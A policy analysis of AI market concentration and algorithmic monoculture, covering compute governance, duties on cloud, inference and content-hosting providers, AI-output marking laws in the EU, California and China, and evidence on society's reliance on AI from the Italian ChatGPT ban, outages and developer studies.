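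### Who has the chips and the customers

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent.

Much of the remaining compute probably goes to recommendation systems, image generation and other work, so the leaders' share of language models could be far higher. Their share of compute may also grow. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. They would reach about 40 per cent in two and a half years and 80 per cent within five.

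Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from companies like these. Rival models can therefore depend on the same data centres. An outage could then disable them together, but sharing data centres wouldn't make them misjudge the same job applicant.

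Market shares depend heavily on what is counted. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69 per cent of what businesses spend on deploying AI, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic's share of spending on direct access to models through software rose from 40 to 55 per cent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

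The order is very different on OpenRouter, where 26.5 per cent of requests in the week beginning 19 October 2026 went to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 18.5 per cent to OpenAI's and 5.5 per cent to Anthropic's.

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared market shares gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated. Menlo's figures for direct access give about 3.5 companies in 2025 and 2.5 in 2026, while OpenRouter's requests give about six. A business survey weighted by spending gives more weight to expensive models, and a count of requests gives more to cheap ones. A count of decisions would measure monoculture better than either, since a cheap model that screens a million applications can do more harm than an expensive one that writes software.

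### New models since August 2025

In the available figures, open-weight models gained share after the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the duties had deterred new developers. Menlo Ventures found that their share of business use rose from 11 to 19 per cent in the following year, although they still received only 4 per cent of spending. On OpenRouter, where developers care more about price, by June 2026 they had reached 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be matched to a named model, according to Tunguz (2026).

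Competition among open-weight developers has grown too. Tunguz (2025) reports that DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80 per cent in early 2025 to 40 per cent by December because Qwen and other Chinese models gained ground. In October 2026, Meta released an open model with 816 billion parameters, days after releasing a closed model that Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, places at the frontier. Mistral and Amazon also published the weights of new models in late 2026.

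However, 61 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models goes to Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 89 per cent goes to Chinese models, including Kimi. So even when many models are available to download, only a few may be widely used.

None of this shows that the EU's rules encouraged entry. Open models were also becoming much cheaper, and even more developers might have entered if the duties had not existed. Many developers may have ignored the law. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that explicit references to the Act remain rare on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models.

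Rules can also reduce the choice of models in one region without reducing the number worldwide. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A better test of the EU AI Act would compare which models Europeans and Americans can use, and how soon after release.

### Would more developers mean fewer shared errors?

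Adding developers may do little to make models' errors more varied. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models were both wrong, coming from the same company made them more likely to give the same answer by only about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and about 7 points on the other.

Some models with no publicly stated connection made almost identical mistakes. One from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

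*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that rival models converge because they are trained on much of the same internet text, adjusted with similar human feedback and built to similar designs. Another competitor that does the same would add little variety. At the study's average error correlation of 0.77, averaging three models is worth 1.18 independent forecasts, averaging six is worth 1.24, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.30. Reducing the correlation to 0.42 would make three models worth 1.63, a much larger gain than doubling their number.

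Job applicants can still benefit greatly when employers use several models. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview when firms chose models at random. If all 20 firms had used the same model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 per cent would have got none. Using models that are only partly different therefore prevents many exclusions, even though it adds little when someone averages their answers. Applicants' protection depends on the number of different models that employers use, which needn't match the number of companies that make them.

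### Licences and central projects

The case against compute governance is stronger for policies that let a government decide who may build or run large models. A licensing requirement can exclude a developer however rich it is. Aguirre's proposals for licensing AI and requiring remote permission to use large clusters would give regulators this power.

Some proposals would reduce the number of frontier projects on purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between allied governments and companies that would get first access to most advanced chips and carry out most frontier training. According to the paper, this could cut the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Other developers could still make smaller models or build on the partnership's models, but building on them might produce thousands of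 products that share one base model.

Sastry and colleagues warn that central authority over compute concentrates control of an increasingly important economic and political resource. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against rivals, and officials might use it to entrench inequality or suppress dissent. Requiring several parties to approve a training run could spread power, or it could give each party a veto over technical progress.

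Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, call suspicion of bias "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. The safeguards they propose would mostly protect smaller users. Compute rules would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale AI computing, and the law would limit what regulators could demand and let courts review their decisions. These safeguards would help keep small developers in the market, but they wouldn't stop a regulator from favouring one large developer over another.

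### Export controls as a counter-case

Compute policy might also increase the number of models by separating countries' AI industries. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Sastry and colleagues expect such controls to encourage China to build its own supply chain. Chinese developers might then use different chips, designs and data, and produce models that make different mistakes.

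China has many separate developers, although only about 10 per cent of global AI compute has gone there since 2022, compared with 72 per cent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But export controls may not be the reason China has so many developers. It had its own technology companies and reasons for wanting its own models before the controls began, and a shortage of chips could equally have prevented some developers from entering.

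Separate models also may not differ in the way that matters. Chinese and American developers can train on much of the same public text and use the same published research. American companies can also download Chinese models, so the two countries may end up sharing base models despite their separate chip supplies. Export controls are a risky way to pursue variety because they shut out developers who would have used the chips to build something new.

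### Using compute policy to add variety

Governments could instead provide computing power to groups that lack it, such as the academics, start-ups and low- and middle-income countries that Heim and colleagues mention. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whoever controls computing power also decides what gets built and evaluated, so public provision could change which questions researchers ask as well as how many models they make.

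At The Future Society's 2023 prices, €1 billion of public money would pay for about four models at 10^25 FLOP or 16 at 10^24. The 16 smaller models would probably add more variety, particularly if each team had to use different data or methods. Teams that all trained on the same web pages would produce similar models. The models would also need users. A hospital is unlikely to choose a less accurate model for the sake of national variety, because it would bear the extra errors while other hospitals' patients shared the benefit.

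Access programmes can work against variety among models, depending on what they provide. Free use of chips lets a university train its own model. Free credits for a leading company's model may help the university's researchers sooner, but they also add users to a base model that is already popular.

Public computing could also support tests of how often models fail the same people. Such tests need far less computing power than training a frontier model, and buyers could use the results to see which combinations of models offer real variety.

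Buyers would need that information if a purchasing rule required public bodies to use a second supplier. Suppose a benefits office's model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of eligible claims, and a second model with the same error rate reviews every rejection. If their errors are independent, the second model will catch 95 of every 100 wrongful rejections. If both suppliers built their models on the same base model, it may catch almost none. The rule would therefore have to require suppliers to name their base models and the office to test both suppliers' models on the same past claims before it signs a contract.

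## What can be asked of the companies that host and run models?

A benefits office that buys an AI tool usually deals with one company, but several others are involved between the developer of the base model and the person whose claim the tool assesses. A government could place duties on any of these companies, though which duties make sense depends on what each company can observe.

### From developer to reader

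A developer often trains its model on chips rented from a cloud provider. An inference provider then runs the model and sells the outputs to users directly or to companies that build products on the model. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face offers the files for download. Content hosts, such as streaming services, social networks and archives of scientific papers, distribute the outputs meant for the public.

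| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Who rents the chips, which chips, for how long and how hard they work | The customer's code and data |
| Inference provider | Which account sent each request, how many tokens it took and, often for a limited time, the text itself | What the customer did with the answer, or what rival providers' models answered |
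| Model-hosting site | The model files and the number of downloads | How people use a model after downloading it |
| Content host | The content and the size of its audience | Whether AI made the content, unless it carries a mark or the host has a good detector |

Companies closer to the audience know more about what AI output means and how many people it reaches, but less about the computing used to produce it. A streaming service knows how often people played an AI-generated song, but not how many FLOP were used to generate it. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google trains models, rents out chips, runs models for customers and owns YouTube, so a rule has to specify which of Google's businesses it covers.

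### What a cloud provider can tell from the bill

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding. Under this proposal, providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules.

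Cloud providers already have most of the information, because they need it to bill customers and maintain their machines. They know which chips a customer rented and for how many hours. They can also measure power use and the traffic between machines. From this, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and can estimate how many operations the work took, without reading anything the customer wrote.

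The same method can't show what the work was for. Cloud services are normally designed so that providers can't inspect customers' code or data, which means providers can't confirm which model a customer is running or what data went into it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

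For the four diffuse risks, the purpose of the work often matters more than its volume. Suppose a vendor uses a model like GPT-5 to screen a million job applications a day, at 5,000 tokens each. The vendor would need between 10 and 350 H100s, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about the model and how efficiently chips run. It would influence a million people's job prospects every day but look like any other modest customer, and its bill would be the same if it used that much compute to help students with homework.

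Heim and colleagues focus on customers with enough compute to build frontier models. There are few of these, so the checks can be thorough without burdening everyone else. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues would extend record-keeping to domestic customers working at the frontier. These measures are a sensible way to find a secret training run, but they would do little about monoculture, because the customers who matter there are numerous, mostly small and willing to identify themselves.

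Aggregated billing records might still help. Heim and colleagues suggest using them to study national trends in computing. If cloud providers grouped customers by industry, a government could see how quickly insurers or hospitals were renting more AI chips. But many organisations buy AI through an inference provider that rents the chips, so their use would appear under the technology industry.

Cloud providers' power to enforce rules is similarly imprecise. They can close a customer's account, but they can't yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code. Without doing so, a regulator who objected to a vendor's hiring model could only have the provider shut down everything the vendor runs there.

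### Twenty tools for governing inference

Inference providers can do much more, since they handle each request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, drawing mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already deploys commercially.

| Type of mechanism | Purpose | In commercial use | Examples |
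|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Record what a model is doing | 4 of 6 | Counting tokens per request, linking requests to an account |
| Verification | Give reason to trust the records | 4 of 7 | Reporting test results, logging the sources behind an answer |
| Enforcement | Limit what a model or customer can do | 7 of 7 | Filtering outputs, limiting each customer's rate of use, suspending a deployment |

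Enforcement is the most advanced group because providers have their own reasons to limit customers and block abuse. They have few commercial reasons to prove to outsiders that their records are accurate.

A rating of "currently deployable" means only that the underlying technology is in production. Ansari writes that the rating applies to a cooperative provider and to users of low to medium capability. He rates no mechanism adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

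Assuming that companies will cooperate is less troubling for diffuse harms than for a secret weapons project. A company that sells a lawful hiring tool has no obvious reason to falsify its token counts, especially if it bills customers by the token. It would have a reason if a tax or cap depended on the counts, and a regulator would then want independent proof. Protected hardware that can run models and certify what it is doing could be ready within two or three years. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer is roughly five to ten years away on Ansari's scale.

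Providers also delete many of their records quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content left out of the logs or have nothing kept at all. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. Deleting them protects users, but someone may apply for jobs for a year before suspecting that one model is behind all the rejections. Providers could keep simple counts after deleting the text if someone decided in advance what to count.

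Sorting requests by purpose is harder than counting them. Ansari considers logging which parts of a model are active, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The pattern of active parts could distinguish writing code from recalling facts. It probably wouldn't separate a hiring decision from a book review, because both involve reading a text and judging it. No provider in the survey offers this kind of logging to customers.

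Models that people run on their own hardware fall outside nearly all of these mechanisms.

### Marking what AI produces

Lawmakers have so far placed more duties on AI output than on the computing behind it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Organisations that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Different rules apply to art and satire, and to text that a human has reviewed and an editor takes responsibility for.

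The duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but made only one change to the timing of Article 50. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their systems' output, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

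Whether Article 50 applies does not depend on the computing used to train a system or on its number of users. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the Commission and the AI Board have judged adequate, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that common technical standards are still being prepared, so it is unclear how companies should mark content in some situations.

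Marking text is harder than marking a picture because text has no obvious place to hide the mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes the method Anthropic announced for future Claude models. The watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses, and software can later estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. It doesn't identify the user, their organisation or the conversation. Critics worried that it would make the writing worse, but Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words.

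Readers can't see such a watermark, so it is of little use to the public until content hosts look for it and display the result. China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to many kinds of content and hidden labels to the files, and require platforms to check uploads for the hidden labels. If a file has no hidden label, the platform must still warn readers that AI may have made it when the uploader says so or the platform finds other signs.

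California's AI Transparency Act also covers several kinds of company in the AI supply chain, but only above certain sizes. It applies to generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. Their developers must offer a free tool that lets people check whether the system made or altered an image, video or recording, and must embed hidden information about the origin of such content. These duties were due to start in January 2026, but an amending law, AB 853, delayed them to 2 August.

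AB 853, enacted in October 2025, extends the Act to three more groups:

- **Large platforms:** From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million users, the figure in Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act*, must look for origin data in the content they distribute. They must tell users when they find it and LexBlog adds that users must be able to inspect it easily.
- **Model-hosting sites:** From the same date, they may not knowingly offer a generative system that fails to add the required information. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that this applies whether or not the site charges for downloads.
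- **Makers of cameras and other recording devices:** From 1 January 2028, they must give users the option of embedding origin data in what they record, according to GovBuddy.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists penalties of $5,000 per violation. Late amendments removed several duties the bill originally placed on platforms and device makers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

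California's rule for model-hosting sites is unusual because it applies at the last point where anyone can check an open model before it spreads. It is also narrow, because the Act's marking duties cover images, video and audio but not text. A site could presumably keep offering a language model that ranks job applicants. The word "knowingly" may also excuse sites that never test what they host.

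Marks on AI output can help with one part of epistemic erosion, because readers who know that AI wrote an article can decide how carefully to check it, but the marks don't show whether the article is accurate. Much of people's reliance on AI also goes unmarked. The EU's marking rule exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user put in. If someone asks a chatbot what to think about a new tax and then writes a column in their own words, the column has no watermark. The other three risks hardly depend on whether people can recognise AI output. For example, if all the other employers use the same model, a rejected applicant gains little from learning that AI wrote the rejection letter.

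### Deezer and the preprint server

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of its uploads. It uses a detector to find these tracks, labels the ones it finds, and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

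Even that overstates how much people listen to AI tracks, because up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that figure still held, genuine listening to them would be only about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. Deezer excludes manipulated streams from royalty payments.

arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, tried a limit on submissions instead. Its monthly total took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two more years to reach 40,363. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. From 1 October, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month.

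The total can still grow under this policy, because a limit per person doesn't limit the number of people. Just over 20,000 submitters sending two papers each would match September's total. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A team of ten could post 20 papers a month. Inference providers would face the same problem if they tried to control the spread of AI by limiting each customer's rate of use, since any number of new customers can sign up.

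The two hosts were trying to control different things. Deezer reduced what uploaders could gain by withholding recommendations and refusing to pay for fraudulent streams, but uploads have risen steadily since it introduced its detector. arXiv pays nobody and has much less influence over what people read. Its main reward is a public record of the paper, which authors receive as soon as arXiv accepts it.

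Deezer also had an easier question to answer than arXiv does. It wants to know whether AI made an entire track, which software can often detect without judging the music's quality. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, by contrast, 97 per cent of listeners failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. arXiv allows researchers to use AI as a tool, so signs of AI in a paper wouldn't settle whether to accept it. Moderators would need to know whether the research is sound, which takes an expert's time. The Decoder reports that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and relies on outside peer review to filter some kinds of paper.

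Deezer may have been less successful than it appears, however. Most new songs by unknown musicians attract few listeners, so AI tracks might have had a small share of streams even without labels. The 1 to 3 per cent also leaves out any AI tracks that the detector missed, and Deezer has a commercial interest in the detector's reputation because it licenses the technology to other companies. A better test would compare the audiences for the same AI tracks on Deezer and on a service that recommends them normally.

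Audience size is a better target than the number of uploads for harms that depend on reach. A million songs that nobody hears do little damage to musicians, though hosts must still pay to store and check them. A regulator could ask large content hosts to report what share of views or streams goes to AI-made material, and the EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on the largest platforms. But this approach works only where AI output passes through a public host, so it would miss an employer's AI rankings of job applicants and the work of an AI agent that replaces a clerk.

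### Privacy and lawful speech

The most useful records, an inference provider's logs, are also the most intrusive, because they may contain medical questions, legal problems and confessions that a cloud provider's bill would not reveal. Ansari points out that monitoring each request, unlike monitoring a training run, directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

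A regulator could avoid much of this problem by asking for totals. An inference provider can count how many requests involve job applications, for example, and hand over only the number. Users would still have to accept that software classifies what they write, but many providers already scan requests for abuse. Small categories would need protection, since a report that one person in a village had asked about a rare disease would identify them.

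Rules on content can also conflict with freedom of speech. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September 2026, federal courts had struck down laws on AI deepfakes in Montana, California and Hawaii under the First Amendment. Deezer can leave AI songs out of its recommendations because a private company may choose what to promote. If a US state ordered every streaming service to do the same, it would be restricting the reach of lawful music, and courts might well object.

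Marking is easier to defend than removal or demotion because the content remains available. The law firm Paul Weiss describes Article 50 as an AI transparency requirement. But labels can reduce an audience. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. This is useful if the content is spam, but an honest artist who discloses using AI loses as much engagement as a spammer, and more than an artist who hides it.

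Limits on volume can also block good work. Avasthi (2026) argues that AI tools and automated laboratories now let a scientist go from question to result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Under arXiv's policy, even rejected papers count towards the limit, so the amount of research on the site depends on how much time moderators have. Avasthi is right that a flat limit treats a productive scientist and a spammer alike. arXiv defends the limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools, and authors can wait a month or post elsewhere.

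### When every output is acceptable

Most rules for hosts and providers assume that someone can identify a bad output, a bad customer or a bad model. A filter can block instructions for a weapon because the harm lies in the text. But an accurate news summary can keep a reader from visiting the newspaper's site, and a useful answer can leave a trainee less skilled. To block these outputs, a filter would have to block millions of others like them.

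The harm may not be visible to any company in the chain either. Suppose 20 employers buy hiring tools from five inference providers, which all run the same open model. A qualified applicant applies to every employer and gets 20 rejections. If the employers are spread evenly among the providers, each provider processes only four of the applications, and each rejection looks like an ordinary close decision. The cloud providers can see only that their chips are in use, and the model-hosting site has a record only of five downloads, perhaps from years ago.

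Combining the employers' records would reveal the pattern, but it would also create a database of people's failed job applications. A regulator could learn much the same thing without using anyone's personal data, by sending a few thousand invented applications through all five providers' tools and counting how many every tool rejects. The providers would have to give the regulator access to the tools as employers configure them, and report any change of model, because an update could invalidate earlier results.

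## Do token counts and usage data show how much society relies on AI?

AI companies publish a good deal of usage data, mostly counts of users and tokens. These counts show that use is growing very fast, but they are a poor guide to reliance, because an organisation can use a model heavily and hardly need it, or be unable to work without one it uses only lightly. Invented job applications can't measure reliance either. They can show whether several hiring tools reject the same people, but not how many employers depend on those tools or how well those employers would manage without them.

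### What companies and governments publish

Google processed 980 trillion tokens a month across its products in mid-2025 and 1,300 trillion that autumn, according to The Decoder. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a later monthly figure of 3,200 trillion. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) separately reports 7 billion tokens a minute through direct software access to Google's models. A year later that figure was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Over roughly the same year, the number of people using the Gemini app grew by only about half.

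OpenAI mostly reports how many people use its products. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reach over 2 million businesses, and that people send about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up, which suggests a growing habit. But the detailed trends in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans, so they are little help in judging how far businesses depend on the service.

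China's government publishes a national total for token use. Daily use passed 30 trillion tokens by the end of June 2025, according to TechNode (2025). CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), citing an official survey, reports that it reached 100 trillion by the end of that year and 140 trillion by March 2026. Divided among 1.4 billion people, 140 trillion is about 100,000 tokens each per day, as many words as a novel, so most of that text can't be for people to read.

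It is also unclear what the Chinese total includes. CGTN (2026) cites industry data that put ByteDance's Doubao assistant alone at more than 120 trillion tokens a day in the same month. That would leave at most 20 trillion a day for every other AI service in the country, so the two figures probably count different things.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, measures chips instead of tokens. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100 equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. Of the five developers covered, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, in units of electrical power. Epoch AI inferred much of the rest from financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. Its estimate for Google DeepMind spans 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI is also the only developer for which it divides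 capacity between research and serving users.

| Series | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Google's token totals | All its AI products, or direct software access alone | Which organisations use the models, and for what |
| OpenAI's user data | ChatGPT users, with detailed trends for individual plans | How businesses use the models, and what would happen without them |
| China's daily total | Token use nationwide | In the headline figure, which industries use the tokens |
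| OpenRouter's rankings | Requests sent through OpenRouter | Customers who buy directly from a developer, and most chatbot use |
| Anthropic Economic Index | The work tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand them over entirely | Other companies' models, and who employs the users |
| AI Chip Users explorer | Chips that five leading developers use | Other developers, and the purpose of the work |

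Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter in early March 2026, according to Yang in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. That is very weak evidence of which models American hospitals, for example, rely on.

### The same ten million tokens

Suppose a programmer's coding agent uses 10 million tokens to fix one difficult bug, while a benefits office uses 10 million tokens to decide 10,000 claims, at 1,000 tokens each. Fixing the bug by hand would have taken the programmer 40 hours, and a benefits officer takes 20 minutes per claim.

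| | Coding agent | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 10 million |
| Cost at $2 per million tokens | $20 | $20 |
| Decisions about people | None | 10,000 |
| Human work needed to replace it | 40 hours | About 3,300 hours |

If the model disappeared, the programmer would lose a week. An office that had kept five officers could decide 120 claims a day, so it would need about four months to decide the same batch. Some of the claimants might have no other income.

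Token counts can also change when reliance doesn't. If the office switched to a model that reasons at length and uses 20,000 tokens per claim, its count would rise twentyfold, even though it would be making the same decisions about the same people. Agents inflate token counts further by rereading the same text at each step. For similar reasons, The Decoder argues that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort and that token consumption is growing faster than actual usage.

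Activity can grow faster than finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180 per cent, while projects rose by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

Token counts also depend on prices. When tokens get cheaper, people give AI jobs that weren't worth doing before, and these are often the jobs they would miss least. If a company ranks its staff by how many tokens they use, they can easily use more. Governments may face a similar problem. Fortune (2026) quotes the head of China's National Data Administration calling tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". Officials and companies will probably want a number with that status to go up.

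### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Reliance is better defined as what would stop, and for how long, if the service disappeared. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 was a rough test of this. Its data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April over privacy concerns and allowed it back late that month. Several research teams compared changes in software developers' output in Italy with changes in countries that still had access.

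Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that output in Italy fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days of the country's ChatGPT ban. Output here meant releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to use. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day, normally about 2.4 per cent, dropped by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub didn't measurably change, and releases recovered within days.

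Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users. It found no overall effect on experienced developers, although they closed fewer issues (reported faults and requests) over a slightly longer period. Less experienced developers became about 10 per cent *more* likely to produce something in the first two business days. ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023, and beginners may have been losing time trying to fix it.

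*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months instead of a few days. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' coding output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, code reviews and discussions increased by 9.6 per cent. Beginners gained the most output from having ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. The longer period may explain the difference, since a beginner who is better off without a faulty assistant for two days could still fall behind over a month.

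Neither team found that work stopped, partly because some people got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper found more use of tools that bypass internet blocks, though Bonabi and colleagues argue that this hardly affected their own results. More importantly, ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and few people had yet forgotten how to work without it. A ban today would surely do more damage, but nobody can tell from the 2023 figures how much more.

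Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore studied share prices instead and concluded that the ban hurt Italian firms (working paper summarised in WashU, 2023). Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which could have been very wrong in the first months of ChatGPT.

### When ChatGPT goes down

Outages are a cleaner test than the ban because they come without warning and affect every country at once. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses them to study the stock market. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

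*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined trading by small investors during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared their trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Their trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent. Some of them may have waited to trade until ChatGPT came back.

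Stocks also moved together less while ChatGPT was down, an effect that counting trades or tokens would not reveal. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns during outages, against 17.0 per cent at the comparison times, and market-wide volatility fell too. He's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many small investors the same opinion, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. If that is right, this is algorithmic monoculture in a real market. The evidence is indirect, though, because He couldn't see what investors asked ChatGPT or link its answers to their trades.

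Cheng and colleagues found that trading with AI's help made share prices more informative in the long run. The two results are compatible. Cheng told Lee that this benefit came when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT and might not last once everybody did.

### Work that people refuse to do by hand

An outage usually ends within hours, so it can't show what a longer loss of AI would do. Experiments that take AI away for longer have been hard to run because people don't want to take part.

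METR (2026) paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was banned. With AI, tasks took about 18 per cent less time among developers who had been in an earlier study and 4 per cent less among new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because the tasks people withheld were probably the ones where AI helps most. Lower pay than in the earlier study also discouraged some people from taking part. Still, the developers' unwillingness to do some tasks without AI is evidence of reliance that a productivity figure would not measure.

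For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) persuaded ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in some of their work. They also tended to underestimate how long work would take without AI. One said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment that week. On the other hand, participants understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Ten people chosen for their heavy use, most of them students, don't represent a workforce, but it is still useful to know that even heavy users couldn't predict how they would cope without AI.

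Going back to AI after an interruption may carry its own risk. *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains*, by Xu, Velez and colleagues, found that people whose use of AI had been interrupted were more likely to accept its wrong answers afterwards.

### Three better indicators

These studies point to three things worth measuring in places where a failure would hurt people, such as benefits offices, hospitals and banks.

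**The share of decisions made without human review** is easy to count but also easy to fake. An officer who approves each recommendation after ten seconds could "review" 10,000 claims in 28 hours. The rate at which officers overrule the model doesn't show whether they are checking its recommendations, because a low rate could mean that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking. An office could test this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its officers catch. The result from Xu and colleagues is a reason to repeat the test just after an outage.

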